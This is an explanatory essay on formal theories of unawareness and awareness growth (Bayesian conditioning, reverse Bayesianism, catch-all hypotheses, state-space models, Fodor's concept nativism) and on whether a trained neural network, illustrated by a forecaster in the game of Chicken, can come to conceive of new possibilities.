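# Can a neural network become aware of new possibilities?

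## Awareness growth and implicit hypotheses

Unawareness is the state of not having conceived of a possibility. It differs from doubt, because someone who gives a hypothesis one chance in a million, or even rules it out, has thought of it. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who had never entertained Einstein's special theory of relativity. A person's awareness grows when they conceive of something they could not consider before, and philosophers and economists disagree about how the person's beliefs should then change.

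Most theories of awareness growth describe an agent that assigns a probability to each hypothesis on a list, and then adds a new hypothesis to the list. A neural network, such as a language model, keeps no such list. Any hypotheses it has are implicit in millions or billions of numbers, so it is hard to say what adding one would mean or how an observer would notice. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin raise a practical worry about advanced AI systems that commit to a bargaining strategy early, while their starting probabilities still leave out a relevant hypothesis.

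### An agent with a list

The standard model of rational belief is Bayesian, after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes. A Bayesian agent has a set of possibilities, no two of which can hold together and one of which must hold. To each the agent attaches a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and the credences add up to 1. When evidence arrives, the agent conditions on it. The recipe, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, is short. Drop to zero the credence of every possibility that conflicts with the evidence, then multiply the surviving credences by a common factor so that they again add up to 1. For a hypothesis H and evidence E with a credence above zero:

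P(H given E) = P(H and E) / P(E)

In an example from *The Problem of New Theories*, Aronowitz thinks it about equally likely that there are pears in the fridge or not, and that if there are, her roommate very probably went shopping. Credences that fit her description would be 0.4 for pears and a shopping trip, 0.1 for pears and no trip, 0.1 for a trip and no pears, and 0.4 for neither. When she opens the fridge and sees pears, the last two credences fall to zero, the first two double, and her credence that the roommate went shopping rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

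Then she notices that the pears still have their leaves and carry no stickers. It occurs to her that they may have come from a farm, and that her friend Nina, who grows pears, may have paid a surprise visit. She can't reach this hypothesis by zeroing and rescaling her credences, because Nina's visit was not among the four possibilities, and her credences in those four already summed to one. Supposing that it was on the list all along with a credence of zero doesn't help, since zero divided by P(E) is still zero. A catch-all entry ("or something else") would leave room for Nina's visit without describing it.

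Clark Glymour, the philosopher who raised the problem in 1980, anticipated the reply that an ideal reasoner would have had every hypothesis on the list from the start. By Aronowitz's account, he objected that this reply defeats the purpose of using Bayesian theory to explain how even ideal scientists argue. The reply doesn't help a limited agent either. If she knew which models she was leaving out, she could solve the problem by giving them a little probability. The agent in *Unintended Consequences* (2026), a formal treatment of how people revise their causal models, knows only that she is leaving something out, so she cannot predict which observation would make her abandon her present view.

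Conditioning moves credence around within a space of possibilities, while awareness growth changes the space. Steele and Stefánsson distinguish two kinds of awareness growth, refinement and expansion. Suppose that a cinema is showing one foreign film tonight, which you think will be in French or German and will be a thriller or a comedy. That makes four possibilities. If it occurs to you that the language might be easy or difficult to follow, each of the four splits in two, which is refinement. If it occurs to you instead that the film might be a drama, you gain two possibilities (French drama and German drama) that fall inside none of the old four, which is expansion. The formal test is the length of a possibility, meaning the number of basic statements true in it. Refinement makes possibilities longer ("French, thriller, easy"), while expansion adds more of the same length.

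Philosophers disagree about what should happen to old credences when awareness grows. One popular rule, reverse Bayesianism, keeps their ratios fixed, but Steele and Stefánsson reject it as a general requirement. Philosophers have several arguments for conditioning, which all support the same norms for responding to evidence. *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows* (2022) applies these arguments to awareness growth and finds that they support several different norms, some of which look too weak and others too strong.

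### Evidence, thinking and new possibilities

Credences also change through thinking alone, which people can easily mistake for awareness growth. Some small examples from online discussions help distinguish the two.

When a person first considers that the world might be a computer simulation, their awareness grows, and it is hard to say what credence they could have had in the idea the day before. Later they follow an argument, of the kind Nick Bostrom made famous, that under certain assumptions they should think it rather likely. Their credence goes up, but they haven't become aware of a new possibility. This is a logical update, because they have worked out what their other beliefs imply. If they found a physical trace of the simulation, that would be evidence, and the ordinary formula would apply.

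These kinds of change often happen together. Someone who has only thought of simulations as a sort of video game may hear that people might run them to study the past. This refines a possibility they already had, and they will probably immediately rethink how likely simulations are, which is a logical update. Learning Newton's physics also involves a mixture. Most people would not have thought of the law that force equals mass times acceleration beforehand, but some may well have considered that an object pushed in a vacuum might never slow down, and thought it improbable.

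Logical updating is a problem for Bayesians even without awareness growth. The Stanford entry gives the case of Einstein in 1915, who checked his new theory of general relativity against an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for at least fifty years. He made no new observation, but he found that the theory entailed the old data and rightly became more confident in it. Conditioning cannot explain this, because an agent whose credences obey the probability axioms is usually taken to be certain of every logical truth already. So a change of credence that conditioning cannot explain does not prove awareness growth. A better test is whether the person could have stated a credence in the hypothesis beforehand, if asked. Einstein, once he had his theory, could have done so before he checked it against the Mercury data. The test is rough, though, because asking someone about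 a hypothesis can itself make them aware of it.

Awareness can also grow with little consequence. If you see a rainbow-coloured car, and had never pictured one or thought the words, your awareness has grown. This kind of growth must happen to everyone all the time.

Suppose a forecaster estimates how likely a government is to fall by looking up how often similar governments have fallen and making a few adjustments. A natural disaster then throws the country into chaos and brings the government down. She had not thought of this possibility, but some of the governments in her base rate had fallen the same way, so her estimate already allowed for it. Her awareness grew, but her forecast had not needed correction. In practice, it will often be unclear how far a forecast accounts for possibilities the forecaster never conceived of. The same issue arises for neural networks, because a trained network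 contains many numbers that, like a base rate, reflect causes nobody has listed.

### The parts of a neural network

A neural network is a large calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. The input, such as a picture or a sentence, goes in as a row of numbers. Each unit in the first layer multiplies those numbers by its own weights, adds up the products and, in a common design, passes on the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not. The next layer does the same with the results, and so on until the last layer produces an output, such as a probability for each possible answer. The architecture is the number of layers, the number of units in each, and the pattern of connections between them. For example, the simpler networks trained to recognise handwritten digits in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) had 4,096 units per layer.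 The activations are the intermediate results for one particular input, so they differ from input to input while the weights stay the same. A feature is a pattern or direction in the activations that tracks some property of the input, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural.

A network's weights usually start at random values. A training program runs examples through the network, measures how far the outputs are from the right answers, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this many thousands of times, often saving copies of the weights (checkpoints) along the way. Fine-tuning is a further, usually shorter, round of training that starts from an already trained network and uses new data. Developers normally freeze the weights afterwards, but a frozen network can still respond to new information. A language model's activations,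 for example, depend on everything earlier in its input, so its answers may change during a conversation while its weights stay the same.

A language model assigns probabilities to the tokens in its fixed vocabulary, and a network that forecasts a yes-or-no event assigns them to two answers. These outputs are things that might happen next, not hypotheses about why they happen. Neither network has an explicit list of such hypotheses with a probability for each. Any account of why something happens is spread across learned weights that carry no labels.

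Some programs have explicit hypotheses, which makes growth in their awareness easy to see. Lascarides (2019) observes in *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* that most models of learning refine a distribution over a fixed hypothesis space. The paper instead describes an agent that starts out unaware of factors critical to its task, builds a model of its surroundings that people can interpret, and expands the model as it learns from its own trials and an expert's advice. An observer could identify the step at which the agent added a new factor. With a neural network, an observer can know the exact value of every weight and still not know whether a hypothesis has been there all along.

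### A counterpart who always dares

Macé and colleagues build their discussion around the game of Chicken, and a version of it with a neural network makes a good test case. Two drivers head towards each other. Each can swerve or dare, each would most like the other to swerve, and if both dare they crash. In their version a driver, Alice, faces a counterpart who moves first but can predict her perfectly, and who chooses whatever is best for itself given how she will react. Only her reaction to a dare matters, because the counterpart dares if she would swerve and swerves if she would dare back. They also describe a "crazy" counterpart, who dares whatever Alice's policy is.

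In the first case, Alice's list contains only the best-responding type, and she intends to dare back. She is certain that the counterpart will swerve, but the counterpart dares. Her only hypothesis is therefore false, and since P(E) is zero, applying the formula would mean dividing by zero. In Macé and colleagues' account, she then conceives of the crazy type and chooses new starting probabilities for the longer list, a step they explicitly distinguish from conditioning.

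Suppose that Alice relies on a neural network for her forecasts. Its input is her policy, together with a record of the counterpart's earlier games if there is one, and its output is the probability that the counterpart will dare. Its developers trained it on many thousands of games, all against a best-responder. Alice now faces a counterpart who always dares. If her policy is to swerve when dared, both types of counterpart dare. They differ only if her policy is to dare back, and in that case every counterpart in the training data swerved.

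Suppose the network gives a dare a 1 percent chance. That figure might cover the crazy type, as the forecaster's base rate covered natural disasters, or it might only reflect the fact that networks of this kind seldom output an exact zero. We can't tell which from the number alone. When the dare comes, no division by zero halts the calculation. If the weights are frozen and the input has no record of earlier games, the network will output 1 percent again in every later game. The forecast may change if the input does include a record, and the weights will change if the developers fine-tune the network on games against this counterpart. Whether any of this counts as becoming aware of a player who always dares depends on what we take the network's hypotheses to be.

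### Four things to call a hypothesis space

In learning theory, a hypothesis is a complete function from inputs to outputs. *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes a scientist who has a collection of such functions, the hypothesis space, and picks the one that best explains the data so far. A trained network computes one function and attaches no credence to the others, so this usage differs from the Bayesian list of hypotheses, each with its own credence. At least four different things could reasonably be called a "hypothesis space".

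The broadest is the function class, which contains every input-output function that some setting of the weights would compute. Arpit and colleagues call it the network's representational capacity, and *Model Complexity of Deep Learning* (2021) gives the same set, the family of all networks with a fixed structure, as an example of a hypothesis space. It can be very large. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) found that several successful architectures were rich enough to memorise their training data outright. For the Chicken network, the question is whether some setting of its weights would forecast both types of counterpart correctly. If so, that setting was available once the developers fixed the architecture, and it is then unclear whether anything short of rebuilding the network could count as adding a hypothesis.

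Training may never find that setting, however. The reachable set contains the functions that training would in practice arrive at from the present weights, given the data and the training method. Arpit and colleagues define a close relative, effective capacity, for a learning algorithm A:

EC(A) = { h : h is in A(D) for some dataset D }

Here h is a function, A(D) is the set of functions that the algorithm can reach on dataset D, and A includes the whole training procedure, down to the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. Under this definition, a function counts even if only a very unusual dataset would lead to it. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) has a stricter version, which fixes the source of the data and keeps only the functions that result with probability at least ε, for some ε above zero. The reachable set is closer to this stricter version, but it also depends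 on the network's current weights, so it can differ between two copies of one architecture with different histories. For the Chicken network, one would ask whether fine-tuning on a realistic number of games against always-daring counterparts would lead it to forecast them correctly, and whether its earlier games against best-responders had made that easier or harder.

Both of these sets concern what the network could become. It currently encodes the information that a simple classifier, called a probe, can decode from its activations. Suppose the input records a counterpart who dared three times against an Alice who always dared back. Do the activations contain any pattern that distinguishes this counterpart from a best-responder? If not, could one appear, and would that require further training or just a longer record with the weights frozen?

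The network expresses only the encoded information that shows in its own outputs. The difference between encoding and expressing is easiest to see in a language model, where a final set of weights, the readout, turns the last activations (the hidden state) into a score for each word. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave an early checkpoint of the model Pythia-1B the words "The keys to the cabinet". The checkpoint's own readout scored "is" above "are" as the next word. When they passed the same hidden state through the readout from the end of training, "are" scored higher. They call information available when a probe can decode it from the hidden state, and natively expressed when the model's own readout gives the correct answer the higher score.

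The Chicken network could be in a similar position, with activations that distinguish the counterpart who always dares and a forecast that stays at 1 percent. If further training then made the forecast match the activations, one could call that awareness growth, because the hypothesis had played no part in anything the network did. One could also compare it to the case of Einstein and Mercury, where something already available affects a conclusion for the first time.

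## What formal theories of unawareness require of an agent

Economists and philosophers wrote their theories of unawareness with people in mind. Each theory assumes that the agent has certain things, such as a vocabulary or a ranking of bets, some of which a neural network may lack.

### A single space of states

Economists usually describe what a person knows using a set of states, each a complete description of one way the world might be. An event is a set of states, so the event that it rains contains every state in which it rains. In each state, the person considers some states possible, and knows an event if it holds in all of them. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, asked whether someone described in this way can ever be unaware of anything.

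One of their examples comes from the economist Oliver Hart, who planned a house without foreseeing that city regulations might forbid the driveway where he wanted it. Hart didn't know that the regulations would forbid it, and he didn't know that he didn't know, because the question hadn't crossed his mind. A neighbour who wonders about the regulations but hasn't looked them up knows that he doesn't know.

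It is easy to write down a model in which someone is ignorant in the way Hart was. In one that Dekel and colleagues adapted from earlier work, Dr Watson is at home at night, and there is a human intruder, a canine intruder or no intruder. A human intruder makes the dog bark and a canine intruder makes the cat howl, and in either case Watson realises what has happened. If the night is silent, he fails to conclude, as Sherlock Holmes would, that there is no intruder, and still considers all three states possible. So he doesn't know that there is a human intruder. He also doesn't know that he doesn't know, because he still considers it possible that the dog barked and he does know.

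So Watson looks unaware of the human intruder. But the event that he is unaware of the human intruder consists of the silent night alone. Watson doesn't know in any state that the night is the silent one, so he knows that he doesn't know it, just as the neighbour knows that he doesn't know the regulations. The model therefore has Watson considering the possibility "I am unaware of a human intruder" without having considered a human intruder, which makes no sense.

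Dekel and colleagues proved that no choice of states gets around this. They made three assumptions about unawareness:

- Anyone who is unaware of an event does not know that it holds, and does not know that they don't know.
- Nobody knows of a particular event that they are unaware of it, though they may know that there is something they haven't thought of.
- Anyone who is unaware of an event is also unaware of being unaware of it.

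Suppose that in some state Hart is unaware of an event E. He is then unaware of his own unawareness, so he does not know that he doesn't know that he is unaware of E. But "Hart doesn't know that he is unaware of E" holds in every state, because nobody ever knows such a thing. Hart therefore fails to know something that holds in every state. This can't happen in a standard model, because whatever holds in every state holds in all the states that he considers possible. In symbols, U(E) is the set of states in which he is unaware of E, K(E) is the set in which he knows E, ¬ means "all the other states", Ω is the set of all states and ∅ is the empty set:

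U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅

Whatever E is, there is no state in which he is unaware of it.

One way to avoid this result is to deny that people know everything that holds in every state. *On the state-space model of unawareness* (Rathke, 2023) replaces this assumption with a revised one and keeps a single space. Dekel and colleagues also tried dropping the assumption, along with the assumption that people know whatever follows from what they know. They found a small model in which a person is unaware of some things and knows others, but that person can be aware of a proposition without knowing that it implies itself. When they ruled this out, anyone unaware of one thing was again unaware of everything and knew nothing. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) disputes that the theorem excludes standard models. It distinguishes three notions of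 awareness and argues that a single space may be inadequate for one, but that there is no reason to think it fails for the other two.

Dekel and colleagues argued that the problem arises because standard models use the same states as both the analyst's and the agent's descriptions of the world. Hart's descriptions should be less complete, so that in the states he considers possible, it is neither true nor false that the regulations forbid his driveway. Dekel and colleagues sketched a model with subjective states of this kind. If a statement is true in the agent's subjective state, the agent knows it. If it is false there, the agent has considered it but doesn't know it, and if it is neither, the agent is unaware of it. To apply such a model to a neural network, an observer would have to infer the network's description of the world from its activations or behaviour.

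### A space for each vocabulary

Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, developed a more general model with many state spaces. Each space corresponds to a vocabulary for describing the world, and the spaces form a lattice, with richer vocabularies above poorer ones.

In the cinema example from the previous section, the film is in French or German and is a thriller or a comedy. The top space has four states, such as "French thriller". Two spaces are below it, one for genre alone and one for language alone, each with two states. The bottom space has a single state that specifies neither genre nor language. To move down from a state, you delete whatever the lower space has no vocabulary for, so "French thriller" becomes "thriller" in the genre space.

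Suppose the film is a French thriller, and a filmgoer called Bea has thought about genres but never about languages. The true state lies in the top space, while the states Bea considers possible, "thriller" and "comedy", lie in the genre space. "The film is in French" is neither true nor false in her states, so she is unaware of it. "The film is in French or it isn't" is neither true nor false there either, so she can know that the film is a thriller or a comedy without knowing this tautology. In a single state space, both statements would hold in every state and would be the same event, so she couldn't know one without knowing the other. The impossibility proof depends on treating them as the same event.

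Heifetz and colleagues' model satisfies all the requirements on unawareness that researchers had proposed by then, and it can describe several people at once. For example, someone who thinks in the top space can reason about Bea's narrower view, but Bea cannot reason about the part of that person's view that concerns languages.

Bea's awareness grows when the states she considers possible move up to a richer space. To apply the model, an observer therefore needs to know the agent's vocabulary at two times. "Vocabulary" here means the distinctions the agent draws in describing its situation, which may differ from the words it can produce. For example, a language model can output the word "French" even if the film's language makes no difference to its forecast of how much Bea will enjoy the evening.

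### States built from acts and consequences

Knowing Bea's vocabulary isn't enough to determine how likely she should think a French film is once she starts to consider languages. Karni and Vierø (2010) address this question in *Reverse Bayesianism*. They construct states differently, from the acts an agent could choose and the consequences that might follow. Each state assigns one consequence to every act, which resolves all uncertainty. With n acts and m consequences, there are m^n states.

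In the game of Chicken, let Alice's acts be her two policies, and let the consequence be what the counterpart does. Two acts and two consequences give four states:

| Alice's policy | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve if dared | dares | dares | swerves | swerves |
| Dare back | swerves | dares | swerves | dares |

In state 1 the counterpart best-responds, and in state 2 the counterpart is crazy. If it occurs to Alice that the counterpart might stop the car, there are three consequences and 3 × 3 = 9 states. Four of these are the old states and five are new, so her awareness has grown by expansion. If she instead thinks of a third policy, such as tossing a coin, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states. Each old state has split in two, which is refinement. Karni and Vierø's example of a new consequence is Columbus's discovery of a continent. Their example of a new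 act is Fermi's nuclear chain reaction, a new way to produce the already familiar consequences of electricity and explosions.

Some discoveries do not count as awareness growth in Karni and Vierø's framework. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants out, and the bowls bred the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever. The doctors knew about the bowls and the disease but had not considered that one might contribute to the other. Karni and Vierø class the later discovery as a new link between a known act and a known consequence. On their account, the state containing that link was always conceivable, but the doctors had treated it as impossible.

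By this standard, Alice's awareness doesn't grow when she first thinks of a counterpart who always dares. State 2 was available as soon as she could list her own policies and the counterpart's moves, and she gave it a probability of zero. Macé and colleagues treat the same change as conceiving of a new type of counterpart. The two accounts differ over whether someone who has conceived of the parts has also conceived of every combination of them. In the ordinary sense people haven't, since a chess player who knows all the legal moves has never considered most of the positions they lead to. The same question will come up for networks that already have features that could be combined into a new hypothesis.

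Karni and Vierø infer an agent's probabilities from its choices. Their method requires an agent that can rank every bet on the states, including bets whose prizes are lottery tickets. They treat a state as impossible for the agent if changing the prize in that state never affects the ranking. The Chicken network produces forecasts but does not rank bets, so the method could apply only to the network together with Alice, who acts on its forecasts.

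### Reverse Bayesianism and its counterexamples

Karni and Vierø also assume that some preferences survive the growth of awareness. When an agent discovers a new consequence, it should rank two bets as before if they differ only in states that it already considered possible. Together with the usual axioms of rational choice, this gives them reverse Bayesianism. Write P for the agent's credences before the change and P+ for those after it. For any two incompatible possibilities A and B that both had a credence above zero:

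P(A) / P(B) = P+(A) / P+(B)

Suppose you give a probability of 0.75 to a film being a thriller and 0.25 to it being a comedy. You then realise that it could be a drama, and give that 0.2. The remaining 0.8 is split between the old possibilities in their old ratio of three to one, so the thriller gets 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 and the comedy 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. If you later learned that the film wasn't a drama, conditioning would take you back to 0.75 and 0.25, which explains the name of the rule.

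The rule applies to simple possibilities such as "thriller" but not to negations. "Not a thriller" had a credence of 0.25 when it covered only comedies, and has 0.4 now that it also covers dramas. The rule also doesn't determine the 0.2 credence given to dramas. Karni and Vierø acknowledge this, and reply that standard Bayesian theory has much the same limitation, because it doesn't supply the prior probabilities that conditioning updates.

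Steele and Stefánsson think the rule is right when a new possibility has no bearing on how the old ones compare, and they give three cases in which it does have a bearing. In the first, nineteenth-century physicists had presumably asked whether the measured speed of light depends on how fast the observer is moving. Once Einstein presented special relativity, they saw that it was relevant to this question, and their relative confidence in the possible answers changed. In the second, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she said she had to work late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Someone then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which had not occurred to you. This makes an affair less likely relative to a warm friendship.

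The third case involves refinement. You realise that the film's language might be easy or difficult, and you expect it to be easy because the cinema's owner strikes you as simple-minded. You associate easy language with thrillers, so a thriller now seems more likely. Suppose you began with a credence of 0.5 in each genre, and you now give easy language 0.8 and a thriller 0.7 if the language is easy and 0.3 if it is difficult. Your credence in a thriller becomes 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, and the ratio of thriller to comedy rises from 1 to about 1.6.

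A defender of the rule could say that you were reasoning sloppily before, because you already knew what the owner was like. Steele and Stefánsson answer that you couldn't have drawn the conclusion without the idea of language difficulty, which you gained only when your awareness grew. A better defence splits the change into two steps: awareness grows and leaves the ratios unchanged, and then separate learning alters them. Steele and Stefánsson object that the second step would be spontaneous learning with no motivation. Their objection seems too quick, because the second step could be a logical update, in which you work out what the new distinction implies given your other beliefs. But this defence makes the rule very hard to test, because you may never hold the intermediate credences, and an observer who sees only your credences before and after could not tell whether you had obeyed it.

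Steele and Stefánsson also have a more general reason for rejecting the rule. In their model, a possibility assigns true or false to every basic statement the agent has considered. When the agent considers a new statement, each possibility becomes an assignment over a longer list, so strictly speaking the agent replaces all the old possibilities. "Thriller" used to correspond to two possibilities, one French and one German. After you think of language difficulty, it corresponds to four longer ones. Since any statement may now relate differently to the others, they see no clear boundary between the credences that awareness growth affects and those it doesn't.

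They consider a weaker principle, which keeps credences fixed conditional on the agent's old view of what was possible. In the drama example the old view was "thriller or comedy", and the principle holds because 0.6 / 0.8 is still 0.75. In a refinement nothing lies outside the old view, so the principle would forbid any change to the old credences, and the simple-minded owner case is a counterexample. They leave open whether the principle holds for expansion. Either way, the ratios between an agent's old credences are not a reliable sign of whether its awareness has grown.

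### The dispute over catch-alls

Some philosophers would give the agent a catch-all hypothesis from the start, so that the space never has to be replaced. You would then begin with "thriller", "comedy" and "something else". When you think of dramas, "something else" splits into "drama" and "something else again". Every case of awareness growth then becomes a refinement.

Critics mostly object that nobody can give a catch-all a sensible probability. Wesley Salmon, a philosopher of science, pointed out that it covers every hypothesis no one has thought of yet, so nobody can work out how likely the evidence would be if it were true. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that the idea makes sense from the agent's point of view. To define "everything else", she would need to grasp the set of all possibilities and subtract the ones she can describe, but by assumption she can't describe the whole set.

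*The Nature of Awareness Growth* (de Canson, *Philosophical Review*, 2024) defends catch-alls, such as "some other theory". De Canson argues that people can know a good deal about a possibility whose content they can't specify. If a friend who loves experimental literature gives you a wrapped book, and you can think only of novels and poetry, you have good reason to think that it is neither. A physicist who knows how many theories scientists have abandoned can likewise be confident that nobody has formulated the true theory. Specific hypotheses can also be as obscure as catch-alls, since someone with no training in physics understands "quantum gravity" no better than "some other theory".

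De Canson also argues that orthodox Bayesians need catch-alls whether or not anyone's awareness ever grows. In their theory, an agent who has a credence in a proposition must also have one in its negation. If "novel or poetry" doesn't cover every possibility, the agent must have a credence in "neither", which is a catch-all. On this view, becoming more aware means drawing finer distinctions. The person with the book had lumped every other genre together, and can now tell short stories apart from the rest.

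*On Algebra Relativisation* (de Canson 2024) raises this objection to Steele and Stefánsson. If an agent's possibilities are only the ones she can describe, then someone who can name only thrillers and comedies must be certain that the film is one or the other. Ordinary decision theory then implies that she should be willing to bet her life on it. This is absurd, since her failure to name a third genre gives her no reason to think there isn't one. De Canson proposes that the space of possibilities should instead include whatever the agent takes to be possible. Alice makes a bet of this kind when she plans to dare back.

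It is less clear how much a catch-all would help her. Suppose Alice gives the best-responder 0.9 and "some other type" 0.1. To respond to evidence, she also needs a probability that another type would dare, and she might guess 0.5. If the counterpart dares, she can condition without dividing by zero, and her credence in "some other type" rises to 1. She has learned that she was wrong, but she still has no basis for predicting what the counterpart will do next except the 0.5 she made up.

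De Canson's view faces two further objections. The first is that some agents do take their list to be complete. She concedes that such an agent doesn't fit the orthodox theory, but she regards this as a case of an older problem with the theory, which requires people to recognise every necessary truth. She notes that even this agent doesn't give "other" a credence of zero, because the agent doesn't entertain it at all. The second objection comes from Steele and Stefánsson, who allow that an agent may have a credence in a catch-all but say it isn't obvious that rationality requires one. The Chicken network's 1 percent chance of a dare would count as a catch-all only if it covered types of counterpart that the network had never met.

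### Possibilities present but not considered

The agents described so far either have a possibility in their space or lack it. But people often overlook things they know. Franke and de Jager (2008) model this kind of unawareness in *Now that you mention it* by giving the agent a complete background space and a filter that hides part of it.

In their example, Little Bo Peep has lost her keys, which could be in her pocket, on the nail by the door, beside the phone, in the car or in the sugar jar. These five possibilities make up the background space. The filter consists of the possibilities she isn't attending to (the car and the sugar jar) and the assumption, for each, that the keys aren't there. She works with the possibilities that her information leaves open and that also pass the filter. At first her information rules nothing out, so these are the pocket, the nail and the phone.

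She searches all three and finds nothing. Her information now leaves only the car and the sugar jar, but the filter hides both, so the overlap is empty and she has no possibilities left, like Alice after the unexpected dare. Then Little Jack Horner asks whether she left the keys in the car. After his question, the filter no longer hides the car, so the overlap becomes "car" and she goes to look. Jack has not told her where the keys are, and her information has not changed.

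Before Jack speaks, Bo behaves as if she were certain that the keys aren't in the car. Franke and de Jager call this an implicit belief and distinguish it from an explicit one, which the agent could state. If asked to list her beliefs about the keys, Bo wouldn't mention the car, even to say that the keys are either in it or not. An implicit belief is also unusually easy to undo. In one version of the story, a passing motorist sounds a horn, and being reminded of the car is enough to undo Bo's belief. If she had instead had a credence near zero that the keys were in the car because she had searched it an hour ago, the horn would make no difference. An observer can therefore sometimes distinguish unawareness from very low credence by bringing up a possibility without giving evidence for it and seeing whether the agent's behaviour changes.

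This test needs care, because mentioning a possibility often conveys evidence too. In another of their examples, Farmer Pickles has no eggs and can't bake a cake, and Bob, an expert baker, asks whether he has thought of making shortbread. Pickles hadn't thought of it, and he didn't know that shortbread needs no eggs. He works this out from the suggestion, since it came from a helpful expert. If he had only seen a photograph of shortbread in a cookbook, he would still have had to check the recipe.

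De Canson's note in *Mind* distinguishes two senses of awareness. In one, people are aware of what they are currently thinking about, and in the other, of whatever they could understand or articulate. Bo was unaware of the car only in the first sense, while the nineteenth-century physicists were unaware of relativity in both. Franke and de Jager deal only with unawareness through inattention. To apply their model, an observer must first establish that something in the agent already corresponds to the possibility, because otherwise the filter has nothing to hide. Their model is a natural one to try on a network whose weights stay frozen while its input changes.

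### Four requirements

The models disagree about a good deal, but between them they suggest four conditions to look for in a trained network:

- The agent has a set of conceived possibilities that falls short of everything an observer could describe. The observer needs some way to find its boundary other than by listing what the architecture allows.
- There is a before and an after, and the later set contains something that the earlier one lacked. A changed credence in an old possibility is not enough.
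- The agent's earlier attitude to the new possibility was different from giving it a credence of zero. Evidence of this could be that a bare mention changes what the agent does, or that the agent could not previously have represented the possibility at all.
- The change makes a difference to what the agent would choose or forecast in at least some situation. It need not make a difference in every situation.

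## The argument that learning cannot add new concepts

Looking for a before and an after only makes sense if learning can add something. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor argued for more than thirty years that it can't. He was writing about people's concepts, such as "dog" or "carburettor", which are the parts that make up thoughts. In his view, learning can show people which of their concepts fit the world, but it can't give them concepts they had no way to express before. If he was right and his reasoning also applies to neural networks, training could not make a network aware of anything new.

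### Three versions of the argument

*Radical Concept Nativism* (Laurence and Margolis, 2002) illustrates the argument with a common type of psychology experiment. An experimenter shows someone cards with coloured shapes and asks her which ones are "flurg", a made-up word that means green. She first guesses that it means circular. The experimenter tells her that a red circle isn't flurg, so she tries other ideas and eventually settles on green. She has learned what the word means, but she must already have had the concept of green, or she couldn't have considered it as an answer.

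Fodor thought that all concept learning would have to work like this:

1. To learn a concept is to form hypotheses about what it applies to and test them against experience.
2. Nobody can test a hypothesis that they can't already express.
3. So anyone who learns a concept could express it beforehand.
4. So learning never increases the range of things a person can express.

Fodor accepted that people might acquire concepts in other ways, such as brain surgery, a pill or a blow to the head. He didn't count these as learning, because nothing in the experience would be evidence about what the concept applies to. He believed that only hypothesis testing could connect experience to a concept in this way.

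His view of what follows from the argument changed over time, and *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) distinguishes three versions. The 1975 version is about expressive power, meaning everything a person could express by combining the concepts they have. Rule and Piantadosi compare this to a programming language, since no program written in Python will let Python express something it couldn't express before. This version leaves unclear whether a new combination of old concepts, such as "small or red", counts as learned.

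In 1981 Fodor suggested how learning could change what a person can think with, even though it adds nothing to their expressive power. The mind might hold a combination of existing concepts as a hypothesis for testing, while reasoning, memory and perception have no access to it. If the tests go well, the rest of the mind can start using the combination. But Fodor also argued that very few of the concepts we have single words for are combinations of simpler ones. For example, the verb "paint" can't mean "cover with paint", because a paint factory that explodes may cover bystanders with paint without painting them. It can't mean "intentionally cover with paint" either, because Michelangelo did that to the tip of his brush whenever he dipped it, and he wasn't painting the brush. Fodor concluded, though he said he wasn't convinced himself, that nearly all such concepts are primitive, so people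 can't learn them and must have them innately, including the concept of a carburettor.

In the 2008 version, Fodor dropped the exception for combinations. To test whether a word applies to things that are green or triangular, a learner has to think of things as green or triangular, and anyone who can do that already has the concept. So nobody learns any concept, simple or combined. By then Fodor had stopped claiming that unlearned concepts must be innate. He suggested that people learn a rough stereotype from examples, and that the brain then gets from the stereotype to a concept without any reasoning.

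The 2008 version is the easiest to answer. In *Learning Matters* (2011), Margolis and Laurence describe a dancer who missed a class and watches her classmates perform a Scottish dance with eight moves. She builds up a description of the dance, watches again, and corrects her mistakes until she notices the one move she had left out. She then knows what the right description must be, although she hasn't yet put it together. Her evidence came before the concept, so the learning isn't circular. In the more usual case, she would put the full description together and then check it. Margolis and Laurence argue that learning is then a process that takes some time, and acquiring the concept is one of its stages. These replies seem right, but they don't affect the 1975 version, because the dancer could already express each of the eight moves and the idea of one following another.

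### What changing the weights leaves unchanged

Rule and Piantadosi reject Fodor's conclusion, but they think his reasoning applies to many kinds of learning system. A Bayesian learner can't add to its list of hypotheses by conditioning, and a deep neural network has a similar limitation. Each setting of its weights is in effect a hypothesis about how to get from inputs to outputs, and training searches for a setting that predicts well. Training doesn't change which settings are possible, so it doesn't change what the network could learn by having its weights set.

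Suppose the developers fine-tune the Chicken network until it forecasts both the best-responder and the crazy counterpart correctly. By Fodor's reasoning, fine-tuning has only found a setting that was there all along.

But the setting was "there" in a much weaker sense than the concept of green was for the woman sorting cards. She thought of green as a possible answer and compared it with the evidence. The training program only makes a series of small adjustments to the current weights, so neither it nor the network ever considers the final setting as a candidate. So step 2 is false of networks if "express" means what it means for the woman, and true only if it means that the architecture permits the setting.

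### New symbols for old things

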